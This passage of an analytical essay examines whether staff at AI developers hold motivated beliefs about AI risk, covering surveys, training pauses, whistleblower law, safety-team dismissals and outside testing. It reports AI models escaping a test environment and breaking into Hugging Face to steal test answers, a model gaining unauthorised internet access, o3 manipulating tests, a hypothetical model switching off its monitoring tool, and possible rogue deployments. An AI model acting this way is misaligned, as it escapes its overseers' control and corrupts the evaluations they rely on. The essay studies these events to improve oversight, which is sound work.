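The clearest evidence of a split comes from *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published in November, which drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the two companies' internal debates. The sources said many employees no longer believed that the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were,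 and some feared that executives would put profit first.

The first accusation is of false belief and the second is of moral hazard. The employees' complaint resembles the gap that Feynman found between NASA's engineers and managers, although NASA's managers gave him a numerical estimate of the risk. Mills's sources were anonymous, and worried people have more reason to talk to a reporter than contented people do. OpenAI responded that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

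Samuel Marks, who leads a research team on overseeing AI at Anthropic, describes almost the reverse pattern. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as writing that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." If this is true, it is some evidence against the theory of motivated belief, because senior staff usually own more shares and have more of their reputation invested in the company.

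Both accounts could be right if Marks meant senior researchers and Mills's sources meant executives. People can also worry about extinction in general while dismissing the problems of a particular model. At Anthropic, comparisons by seniority are also confounded by when people joined. Its founders left OpenAI over safety concerns, so its longest-serving staff may have been worried when they arrived, while newer recruits may have joined for other reasons. A survey could separate these possibilities if it recorded people's rank, shareholdings, date of joining, and estimates of both extinction risk and the risks from particular models.

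Jacob Coxon, whose resignation prompted Marks's comment, had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Nolan, he said that OpenAI's staff had not fully absorbed what was at stake, whereas Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were caught in a race. The first description suggests indifference or denial, and the second suggests that staff knowingly took a risk. Beliefs about safety may therefore differ between companies.

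Off-the-record conversations also suggest that many researchers know they are taking a serious risk. In a June 2026 podcast interview with Qureshi, the journalist Jasmine Sun described long private talks with researchers at leading developers. Almost all expected AI to destroy many jobs, and most admitted they had no idea what to advise an ordinary 17-year-old. Some thought their technology might kill everyone. Their reasons for building it anyway included hope for humanity, a belief that nobody could stop it, and a wish to secure their own future before machines took over most work. The last reason is close to moral hazard. But Sun chose whom to interview, and people who speak freely about job losses may still fool themselves about whether a model is safe.

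### Low risk now, high risk later

According to Gaydio, a British radio station, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%, but also wrote that "the risk from present models is low". He was concerned about superintelligence, which might arise once AI systems design their own successors. He thought this was "happening faster than we thought".

The two judgments are compatible, because a company's present model can be safe even if a later one would be dangerous. But a release decision depends on the estimated risk of the present model, and a company could estimate that risk as low every time while always expecting the danger to come from a later model.

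Comparing employees' long-term risk estimates with their estimates for each release can show whether they keep assigning the danger to later models. Suppose an employee thinks there is a 5% chance that their company's models will cause a catastrophe over the next ten years, and the company releases 20 models in that time. The average risk per release must then be about 0.26%. If the employee puts the risk of each model at only 0.05% when it is released, the 20 releases add up to a risk of about 1%, a fifth of the original estimate. Employees may have good reasons to lower their estimates, such as a breakthrough in safety research. If they don't, they have been assigning the risk to later models at each release.

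Even an honest employee's early estimates could well be low, because most of the risk may come from the last few models. Developers could therefore ask staff to write down in advance which abilities or failures would make them raise their estimate, and by how much. Anyone could then compare this record with what staff say when a model shows those abilities or failures.

### How industry researchers compare with others

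If working for an AI company makes people optimistic, researchers in industry should be less worried than those elsewhere. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts to rate their agreement with various statements from 1 to 5.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
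| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Industry researchers were the most dismissive on the first statement, but there were fewer than 20 of them, and their difference of 0.3 from the academics could easily be due to chance. They were slightly less confident than the academics about switching off a misbehaving AI, and the least likely of any group to call safety work a waste of time. Only about one in ten of the people Field invited replied, and "industry" covers far more than the few companies that train the most capable models.

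The large difference is between safety researchers and everyone else. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme, and people who think AI is dangerous are more likely to choose such work. The least concerned respondents also tended to know least about safety research, and 63% of all respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek similar things, such as their own survival. The survey cannot show whether the least concerned respondents were unconcerned because they hadn't read the arguments, hadn't read them because they were unconcerned, or had deliberately avoided them.

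A larger survey, of 1,013 AI experts in the United States, found a clearer division over trust. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, conducted it in 2024. Among experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. Motivated belief would explain this gap, but so would company experts' better knowledge of what companies do, or selection, since people who distrust companies may prefer universities. The question was about responsibility in general, which includes privacy and fairness as well as catastrophe.

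Other surveys make Hubinger's estimate look less extreme than it seemed to the public. Nolan cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, assuming AI comes to outperform people at every task. Since Hubinger works on safety, his opinion is a poor guide to the average employee's. Still, none of these surveys shows that people inside the leading developers are much more optimistic than other researchers.

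### Warnings and pauses from the top

Several leaders of AI companies estimate the risk of disaster at levels that would end most other projects. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, and that Elon Musk has put the risk of extinction as high as 20%. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that no developer had solved alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

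People who deny that AI is dangerous don't talk like this, so complete denial is a poor explanation of what these leaders do. But in Bénabou's model, people in denial can admit to a serious risk and still fail to raise their estimate after bad news. A series of estimates from the same person is therefore more informative than a single one.

Some people seem to have changed their minds in 2026. In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that in September Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long expected AI to advance gradually, warned of a meaningful risk of irreversible loss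 of control "in the very near term". He said this as he announced he was joining OpenAI's safety oversight, when a more comforting belief might have suited him better.

Pauses are stronger evidence than statements because they delay work and cost money. Altman said in July that the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause its training. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had announced, on the 18th, a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage at which models learn by trial and error. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes another pause, from September 20 to October 1, in the training and evaluation of its most capable models. This pause followed the discovery that a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

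The September pause is better evidence of realism than the pause after the Hugging Face intrusion. Any company might stop work after its software had broken into another business, and OpenAI could hardly have denied the intrusion, because Hugging Face had detected it and reported it to the police before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. Outsiders might never have noticed the limited internet access that led to the September pause. Both pauses show that a developer in the middle of a race can stop training in response to bad news, which would not happen if collective denial were complete.

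The pauses don't show that OpenAI took the news seriously enough. On August 28, ten days after announcing the first pause, it began training a model that it described as significantly more powerful than any it had released. The September pause lasted 11 days. Whether that was enough depends on what the engineers fixed, and a company could sincerely believe it had fixed the cause of a problem when it had fixed only one symptom. That would be denial about how serious a warning sign is, which is the hardest kind of denial for an outsider to detect.

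### Does optimism survive as a comparison?

Someone who accepts that AI could kill everyone can still believe that their own company is the least likely to cause it. Coxon described Anthropic's staff as racing because they believe no rival would act as responsibly. Marks similarly said that companies across the industry continue because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. PBS notes that Anthropic has presented itself as the more safety-minded developer since its founders left OpenAI.

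The belief that one's own company is safer than its rivals, which is the source of Tan's saviour premium, is compatible with any amount of fear about AI. It is also flattering, and each company has only partial information about the others. Motivated belief should be strongest under these conditions. Anthropic may in fact be safer than its rivals, but a leader's frankness about extinction is not evidence that the comparison is unbiased.

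Surveys could test it by asking the staff of every developer to estimate the risk from each company, including their own. Suppose the average answers from three companies are as follows:

| | Risk from company A | Risk from company B | Risk from company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff of A | 2% | 6% | 7% |
| Staff of B | 5% | 3% | 7% |
| Staff of C | 5% | 6% | 4% |

Staff at every company are worried, but they think their own company is the safest. They rate its risk 3 points lower than its rivals' staff do. Real differences in safety can't explain this gap, because they would affect insiders' and outsiders' ratings of a company alike. Insiders' private knowledge doesn't easily explain it either. Some insiders should learn that their company is safer than it looks and others that it is less safe, and if outsiders judge fairly, these differences should roughly cancel out across the industry.

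The gap would still not prove motivated belief. People may join the company they overrate most, as Van den Steen's model implies, so it would help to ask them before they join and again a year later. Rivals may also be too harsh on one another, and asking academics with no stake in any of the companies would help with that.

Optimism can also persist as a belief that safeguards will arrive in time. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both hope more powerful models will work out how to make their successors safe. Executives add that newer models generally follow users' intentions better, although the consequences can be more serious when they don't. This hope could turn out to be right, but it is also very convenient, because it makes building the next model part of the safety plan. Pachocki holds a version of the view and still favours slowing down, so it isn't necessarily an excuse for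 speed. Asking staff how far they would trust the same plan from a rival would help show whether convenience is shaping their belief.

### Are the pessimists' beliefs motivated?

Many people suspect that developers' alarm about AI is the self-serving belief. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports the accusation that developers exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would protect them from smaller competitors. Hubinger's warning came weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Some observers called it fear marketing, since warning that a product might end the world also implies that it is very powerful.

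Coxon said that many executives and senior researchers express fear privately but choose sensible-sounding words for the press. Axios's reporters, who had talked to dozens of insiders over several months, also found them increasingly alarmed. This counts against the alarm being deliberate hype, since people marketing their work this way should sound more frightened in public than in private. However, Coxon wanted to sound an alarm, and insiders may adjust what they say when talking to reporters.

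The timing of warnings also helps test whether they are marketing. Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence in a February 2015 blog post, months before he and others founded OpenAI, when he had no AI company to promote. Warnings can also antagonize the government, which can restrict a developer's products, and a marketing department would probably avoid that. After Amodei called for a slowdown, President Trump dismissed such calls as a "hoax" that would weaken the United States against China, as The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* reports.

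SiliconANGLE quotes the investor Azeem Azhar as saying that if Anthropic is honest, the danger should appear in its S-1, the document that an American company gives investors before it sells shares to the public. This test is harder to fake because companies can face lawsuits over what they leave out of an S-1. Leaving out the danger would suggest that Anthropic didn't believe its own warnings, but including it would prove little, because lawyers list even remote risks to protect their clients.

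Sincere pessimism can be motivated too. A safety researcher's salary, grants and reputation depend on other people taking the danger seriously. Someone who has spent ten years warning about AI, or has built friendships and an identity around the cause, would lose a good deal if the problem turned out to be easy. The strong views of safety researchers in Field's survey are consistent with motivated pessimism, and the trust of company employees in Pew's survey is consistent with motivated optimism. But selection explains both results equally well, since people may choose work that fits the views they already hold.

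Pessimism about AI can raise or lower a person's status, depending on the audience. Sun told Qureshi that "doomer", a term for people who expect AI to end badly, had become the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley, while founders earned admiration for promising to automate everything. Among people who build AI products, pessimism therefore probably hurts a person's status more than it helps. Sun thought technical safety research was better protected from this stigma, partly because respected pioneers such as Geoffrey Hinton had raised the alarm. Within a community of safety researchers, a person might instead lose friends by announcing that the risk was negligible.

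Mayraz's equation applies to both sides in the same way. In the earlier example, equal and opposite stakes led one person to put a 10% risk at 4% and another to put it at 23%. An outsider who hears only those two figures can tell that at least one is wrong, but not which. Pointing to the other side's motives therefore doesn't show how large the risk is.

The arguments themselves also don't reveal whether either side's beliefs are motivated. *Why They Disagree* analysed the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, who reached 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. The two sides rarely disputed current facts. They differed over forecasts and over what causes what, and within each topic they used similar kinds of premises. That looks like honest disagreement, and the study makes no claim about anyone's motives. But evidence is weakest for forecasts about technology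 that doesn't exist, and motives can influence those forecasts most easily.

Pessimists should therefore face the same test of good and bad news as developers. Christiano's change of mind shows that a safety researcher can respond to bad news, but a motivated pessimist would do that too. How people who expect disaster react when a model passes a hard safety test they expected it to fail would be more revealing. They might say that the model must have recognised the test, and they could be right, since newer models increasingly do. But if they would also have treated a failure as proof of danger, neither result could have reassured them.

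Paid forecasts would expose either bias. In the earlier example with eight security incidents, campaigners who predicted 15 would have been about as wrong as the shareholders who predicted four, and several rounds would show whether either group kept making the same mistake. These forecasts can't directly measure the chance of extinction, because nobody would be alive to be paid if it happened. But they could identify people whose judgment about smaller dangers isn't biased by what they have to gain.

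## Can protecting dissenters break shared denial?

Engineers at NASA and a vice-president at Enron gave warnings that their superiors did not act on. A company that wants to hear such warnings can promise in advance not to punish the people who give them. Bénabou's model explains why a group should make this promise and why it may later want to break it.

### What denial costs before the news arrives

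Before any news arrives, the four-person team from the earlier example can weigh realism and denial across good and bad outcomes alike. Bénabou gives the effect of collective denial on each member's expected welfare as

(1 − q)δ[(δ + s)θL − c − m/δ]

The news is good with probability q = 0.8, and pressing on after bad news is worth θL = −1. Effort reduces the payoff by c = 0.1, and hope and dread have weight s = 0.3. Denial does not directly reduce the payoff (m = 0), and later payoffs are not discounted (δ = 1). The formula then gives 0.2 × (−1.3 − 0.1) = −0.28.

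| Each member's welfare | Realistic team | Team in denial | Effect of denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| After good news (80%) | 1.20 | 1.08 | −0.12 |
| After bad news (20%) | 0 | −0.92 | −0.92 |
| Average | 0.96 | 0.68 | −0.28 |

Denial makes members more hopeful after bad news and less hopeful after good news, but it can't make them expect more, on average, than they will get. After bad news, members in denial expect 0.6 instead of 0. After good news, they also expect 0.6, instead of 1, because they can't fully trust the news. Their average expectation falls from 0.8 to 0.6, which matches how much worse the project turns out on average when nobody ever holds back. The loss of 0.28 consists of 0.2 in damage, 0.02 in wasted effort and 0.06 in hope lost because of the damage.

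Each member should therefore be willing to pay up to 0.28 in advance for an arrangement that keeps the team realistic. The public might pay much more, since these payoffs leave out most of the harm to outsiders.

If θL is positive, denial can be beneficial. In the earlier example of group morale, where θL is 0.2, denial raises expected welfare by about 0.03, so a persistent dissenter would make the team worse off. Denial also does less harm if people are naive and trust every good impression completely, because they then get the full value of good news. The loss in the main example falls to 0.16, and it would become a gain if s were above 1.1.

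### The curse of Cassandra

In Greek myth, Cassandra foresaw disasters but nobody believed her. Bénabou uses her name for the conflict between what a group wants before bad news arrives and what it wants afterwards.

Suppose the team has ignored the bad news and everyone has already pressed on. They still expect 0.6. If a colleague convinces them that the news was bad, they will expect −1 instead, and each loses 0.48 in comfort. They gain nothing, because it is too late to prevent the damage, so each would give up as much as 0.48 to keep the colleague quiet. An AI developer could be in this position after publishing a dangerous model for anyone to download, since it can't take the copies back. A developer that runs the model only on its own computers can still withdraw it.

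If the team can still hold back, facing the news together would raise each member's payoff from −0.92 to 0. But most of the team has to face it at the same time, because a member gains nothing by facing it alone. Bénabou adds that colleagues may suspect the motives of a dissenter whose interests differ from theirs.

People who care enough about hope (in the example, those with s above about 1.83) won't welcome even a timely warning. At an s of 2, each member gets 0.1 if they all deny the bad news and 0 if they all face it, so they would vote unanimously to silence the dissenter. But before the news arrives, denial lowers their expected welfare by 0.62, mostly by spoiling good news, so at that point they would have voted to protect dissenters.

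### News that is bound to come back

Bénabou proposes guaranteeing in advance that bad news will resurface in a form that is hard to ignore, through measures such as whistleblower protection, devil's advocates and an independent press. People who expect the news to come back will get less comfort from ignoring it, so they have less reason to ignore it in the first place.

A simple extension of the example suggests how strong the guarantee has to be. Suppose that after people have pressed on, there is a fixed chance that someone immediately raises the bad news again and everyone accepts it. Those who denied the news then lose the comfort of denial, but they have already done the damage.

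| s | Chance of resurfacing at which realism becomes stable | Chance at which collective denial stops being stable |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Already stable | 14% |
| 0.5 | 24% | 46% |
| 1 | 52% | 68% |

If a team is only just in denial, a modest chance that someone will speak up is enough to end the denial. A team with stronger feelings needs a much higher chance, and everyone has to know in advance about the guarantee of protection for dissenters.

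People find silence reassuring, though, if they believe that a colleague would speak up about bad news. A team in denial thinks there is an 80% chance that the news was good. If it expects bad news to resurface half the time and none does, it should raise that figure to 89%. The table allows for this effect. But if employees are too frightened to speak, their silence isn't evidence of good news, and the team has become more confident without good reason. So protection that exists only on paper could leave a developer more confident than no protection would.

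The remedy also relies on people weighing the comfort of denial against what they could lose by it. Mayraz's wheat-price experiment gives some reason to doubt that they do. If they don't, protected dissenters could still correct a false belief after it formed, but expecting to hear from them would not stop people from forming it.

### What the law protects

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report a crime or a breach of regulations, but much of what worries AI staff is legal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the case of Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024. He risked nearly $2 million in shares he already owned by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. The law offered him little help, though OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

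California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, was written for the AI industry. Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* reproduces its main whistleblower section. From August 2, 2026, the European Union's AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower directive of 2019 to reports of breaches of the Act. In May 2025, a bipartisan group of U.S. senators introduced a federal bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

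| | Whom it protects | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents; other employees only when they report a breach of the law | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate |
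| EU rules | Current and former employees, job applicants, contractors, shareholders, and suppliers' staff | Breaches of the AI Act | The company, a national authority or the EU's AI Office; the public in limited cases |
| Federal bill | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Breaches of federal law involving AI, a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger, or weak security that could let someone steal advanced AI | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, a manager, or a colleague with power to act |

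SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the risk must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also help make a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escape control. New York law, by contrast, can protect someone who reports a danger that threatens only one person.

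Suppose the tester who saw a new model switch off a monitoring tool wants to report it. SB 53 would require the tester to have reasonable cause to believe that the result reveals a catastrophic danger, but the manager insists that it is minor. The law therefore gives the least certain protection to people who report ambiguous warnings, which are the easiest to explain away.

LawAI also finds it unclear which employees count as responsible for safety incidents. The law does not cover contractors or the staff of outside evaluators. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is 0.002% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, though a lawsuit could cost more. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal,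 the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

One part of SB 53 comes close to Bénabou's guarantee. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must run an anonymous internal channel for reports of catastrophic risk, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share each report at least quarterly with the officers and directors it doesn't accuse. Leaders would therefore keep hearing bad news, although they could still explain it away. A report to the attorney general carries no such assurance. LawAI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to step in when nobody has broken the law, so the employee's colleagues may never hear of the report again.

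The EU rules protect more people, including relatives and colleagues who might face retaliation over someone else's report. LawAI considers this important because both members of a couple often work in AI. But the rules cover breaches of the AI Act, not dangers in general, and the Act exempts much research and testing done before a model reaches the market. Reporting a worrying result from an unreleased model may therefore not be protected. It is also unclear how far the rules protect someone who works for an American company in San Francisco.

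The federal bill would cover dangers that break no law, and would entitle people who suffer retaliation to reinstatement with double back pay. But it would protect an employee who reports a danger only if they reasonably believe that the company failed "to appropriately respond" to it. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, warn that an employer could point to any response, even a cosmetic one. This is a serious weakness when beliefs are motivated, because a manager in denial will often have investigated the warning and sincerely concluded that the danger was minor.

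Gitau and colleagues also find that the bill does not cover staff of outside evaluators, breaches of state AI laws or disclosures to the public. It also has no rule for unvested shares, which can matter more than salary. Under the double back pay rule, an employee who earns $400,000 a year and loses $3 million in shares would get $800,000 for a year without work, and might have to sue for the rest.

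The bill had not passed by August 2026. In June, Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons had proposed nearly identical rules as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of a vote. In a September letter to the Senate, ARI (2026), an American group that campaigns for AI regulation, and its allies left whistleblower protection out of their minimum demands and listed it among further measures that deserved attention. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three other frontier AI bills before Congress in early December, none of which would override stronger state laws.

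### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

OpenAI said the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that the company later described a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but gave no specifics and did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face. OpenAI also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust, according to ABC News' *OpenAI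 fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

The researchers replied on October 8 in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking information to the press about new models that would be harder to monitor. They say the leak harmed their own work on an agreement between companies to avoid such models.

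Each of them also had an individual defence:

- Korbak told Forlini's readers, through a public post, that OpenAI had blamed the way he communicated with METR. The letter says he tried to follow policies that the company was still writing as the investigation went on.
- Balesni was discussing the agreement with people outside OpenAI. He says that senior colleagues supported this, that he checked with his managers, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything.
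- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do, and that when she opened a sensitive message by accident she told the executive within minutes.

Outsiders can't tell from these accounts why OpenAI dismissed the researchers. A company in denial might want to silence people who keep raising a danger, but any company with valuable secrets has to be able to dismiss people who mishandle them. Both sides also have a motive to believe their own explanation, whether that the researchers were punished for defending safety or that they were careless. OpenAI may also have reasons that it can't publish without exposing more confidential information.

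An earlier dismissal was just as hard to interpret. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

A dismissal can frighten other employees whatever its true cause. Suppose an employee would lose $2 million in shares if dismissed, and would give up $40,000 to see a concern taken seriously. They will speak only if they think the chance of dismissal is below 2%, so an unexplained dismissal could keep them quiet by raising their estimate only slightly. Korbak and colleagues similarly say that everyone at OpenAI is left "guessing where the line is", and they ask the company to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

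The letter is evidence that the three researchers believed their former colleagues had become afraid, but it doesn't measure that fear. The researchers also worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to end its work with METR, but OpenAI announced a new agreement with METR in November. Fear had not silenced everyone, since Mills's sources were still willing to talk anonymously that month.

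OpenAI's directors could look for better evidence in the reports they receive under SB 53. If employees sent fewer warnings after October while automated monitoring found as many problems as before, fear would be a likely explanation. Another test would be a public petition like "Pacing the Frontier", which 394 OpenAI employees signed in July, according to the letter. A similar petition now would show whether as many are still willing to give their names.

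The laws described above might not have protected the conduct at issue. SB 53 and the federal bill protect reports to officials, managers and certain colleagues, but neither lists METR or researchers at a rival developer as recipients. Warnings that the three gave their own managers might qualify for protection. If they sued under SB 53 and asked for a temporary order, the court would have to consider the chilling effect on other employees.

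### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

Experiments suggest that a devil's advocate assigned to argue against each plan is a weak substitute for an employee brave enough to voice sincere disagreement. In a 2001 study by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and co-workers, people produced more and better ideas when a group member sincerely disagreed with them than when a member was assigned to argue the same position. This was true even when the group knew that the devil's advocate really held the view. In related work by Nemeth's team, a devil's advocate prompted people to think of more arguments for what they already believed.

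Groups usually look for information that supports the option they already prefer. In a 2002 study of business decisions, Stefan Schulz-Hardt and co-workers found that real disagreement reduced this bias more than an assigned devil's advocate did. Even so, Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of earlier experiments found that people made better decisions after hearing a devil's advocate than after hearing only an expert's recommendation.

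These studies were mostly short exercises in which nobody had a fortune or a career at stake. They show that dissent can improve how a group thinks about a problem, but not that it can make people accept news they would rather forget.

A sincere objection also deserves more weight than a devil's advocate's because it is more likely when a model is dangerous. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and a sincere colleague would object to 60% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. The colleague's objection should raise the manager's estimate to 40%. A devil's advocate objects to every model, so their objection alone should leave the estimate at 10%. They can change the manager's mind only by making a good argument.

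Members of an internal safety team often chose the work because they were worried, so their objections may be sincere. But objecting is also their job, and colleagues may discount a warning as what the safety team always says. The team is useful only if it objects to some things and not others. Its existence can also reassure people that someone else has dealt with the danger.

In Bénabou's model, dissenters care less about hope than the rest of the group or have different payoffs. A developer could give its safety team different payoffs by paying it in cash instead of shares, which would leave its members with less financial reason to hope a model is safe. But colleagues could then answer the team's warnings by saying that its members lose no money from delays.

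A record of past warnings would help answer that suspicion. Suppose the team has objected to 8 of 40 models, the company released all 40 anyway, and 5 of those 8 later caused serious incidents, compared with 2 of the other 32. The team's objections would then be informative, whatever its motives. But a company that always listened to its safety team would not release the models the team objected to, so it would have no incidents after release to check those objections against.

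## Can outside testing and advance commitments force bad news into view?

Protecting dissenters achieves little if nobody in the company has found anything to report. A developer can avoid having to deny a bad result by skipping the test. Bénabou notes that many people refuse HIV tests even when the test is anonymous and their country has universal health insurance and strict laws against discrimination. Similarly, far more investors look up their portfolios online on days when the market is up than when it is down.

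### A model of not wanting to know

One version of Bénabou's model explains such choices without assuming denial. In it, people decide only whether to learn the news now, for free, or wait for the outcome. They prefer to wait because a fall in their expectations bothers them more than an equal rise pleases them.

Let v(x) be the value a person now places on expecting a payoff of x. A is the payoff after good news, and B is the payoff after bad news if everyone holds back. Pressing on by mistake costs the person f, and the mistakes of others who stayed ignorant cost them d. Learning the news is worth

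q v(A) + (1 − q) v(B − d)

and staying ignorant is worth

v(q A + (1 − q)(B − f − d))

A person who learns the news avoids the loss f but then expects either A or B − d, depending on what the news is. Without the news, they keep a single expectation, averaged over the possible outcomes, until the end.

In the earlier race of four developers, A is 1.2 after subtracting effort, B is 0, f is 1.2, q is 0.9, and each rival that skips the test adds 1 to d. Bénabou's simplest formula for v(x) is x − γx²/2, where γ is again the strength of the preference for waiting. With γ at 0.2, the two choices compare as follows:

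| Rivals that skip the test | Value of testing | Value of not testing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.62 |

A developer tests only if at least one rival does, so it is stable for all developers to test and also for none to test. Bénabou's Proposition 9 predicts this when other people's mistakes do enough damage. When nobody tests, each developer would give up 0.06 to avoid seeing a result, or 0.26 if its rivals' mistakes harmed it by 5 instead of 3.

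Denial spreads when other people's errors do harm. Proposition 8 gives a slightly different rule for ignorance, which spreads when it widens the gap between the good and bad possibilities. If rivals who skipped the test made the bad outcome milder, perhaps by building computing capacity that the developer could later rent cheaply, the two possibilities would be closer together and testing would be less frightening. In the example, this holds until the benefit reaches about 1.07. Beyond that point, further ignorance among rivals makes the developer less willing to test.

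People are also influenced most by those whose ignorance could harm them most. An engineer has more reason to avoid a test if the chief executive would rather not know the result than if a colleague would.

Nobody has measured γ among the leaders of AI developers. If γ is zero, they will run any free test that could change their decision, whatever their rivals do.

### Tests that end early or come too late

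A large developer would find it hard to justify running no tests, but could more easily defend running a short one. Suppose a dangerous model switches off its monitoring tool in four of every thousand runs, a safe model never does, and a manager initially sees a 10% chance that the developer's model is dangerous.

| Trial runs | Chance of catching a dangerous model | Chance that the model is dangerous after a clean result |
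|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33% | 6.9% |
| 500 | 87% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 0.2% |

A manager who orders 100 test runs will probably see no bad results even if the model is dangerous. The short test does no harm if the manager remembers that a clean result from so few runs is weak evidence of safety. If the manager treats it like a clean result from 1,000 runs, avoiding information has made it easier to deny the danger.

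METR complained in 2025 that it had relatively little time to test two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR still noticed that o3 tended to manipulate tests in its own favour. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety. Competing developers have commercial reasons to hurry, so a short testing period doesn't show that anyone wanted to avoid bad results.

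Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models covertly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that even a thorough test can miss a danger if it is run too late. Until recently, outside testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. They could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development.

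Requiring companies to publish their test results can also backfire. METR acknowledges, in a proposal summarised by PulseAugur, that disclosure could encourage developers to avoid discovering risks. For example, a test might have a 10% chance of finding a flaw, and finding it early would save the company 30 units of money, so the test is worth 3 on average. If the company also had to publish the flaw and lost 40 in sales as a result, the test would be worth −1, and even a manager with no fear of bad news would skip it. A rule that requires companies to publish results therefore also needs to require them to run the tests.

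Bénabou's model suggests testing all the rivals at once, because each developer has less to fear from its own result when it knows the others will also learn theirs. METR tried something close to this for its *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), using non-public information that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it during February and March. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which they would run without permission, but could not make them hard to stop. It tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. Participation was voluntary, however, so a developer that feared the result most could have declined.

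### Evaluators inside the company

An outside evaluator can raise bad news again after insiders have explained it away. In the earlier team of four, a 14% chance of that happening was enough to end collective denial when s was 0.3, but the chance had to be 68% when s was 1. The actual chance depends on what evaluators can see and whom they can tell.

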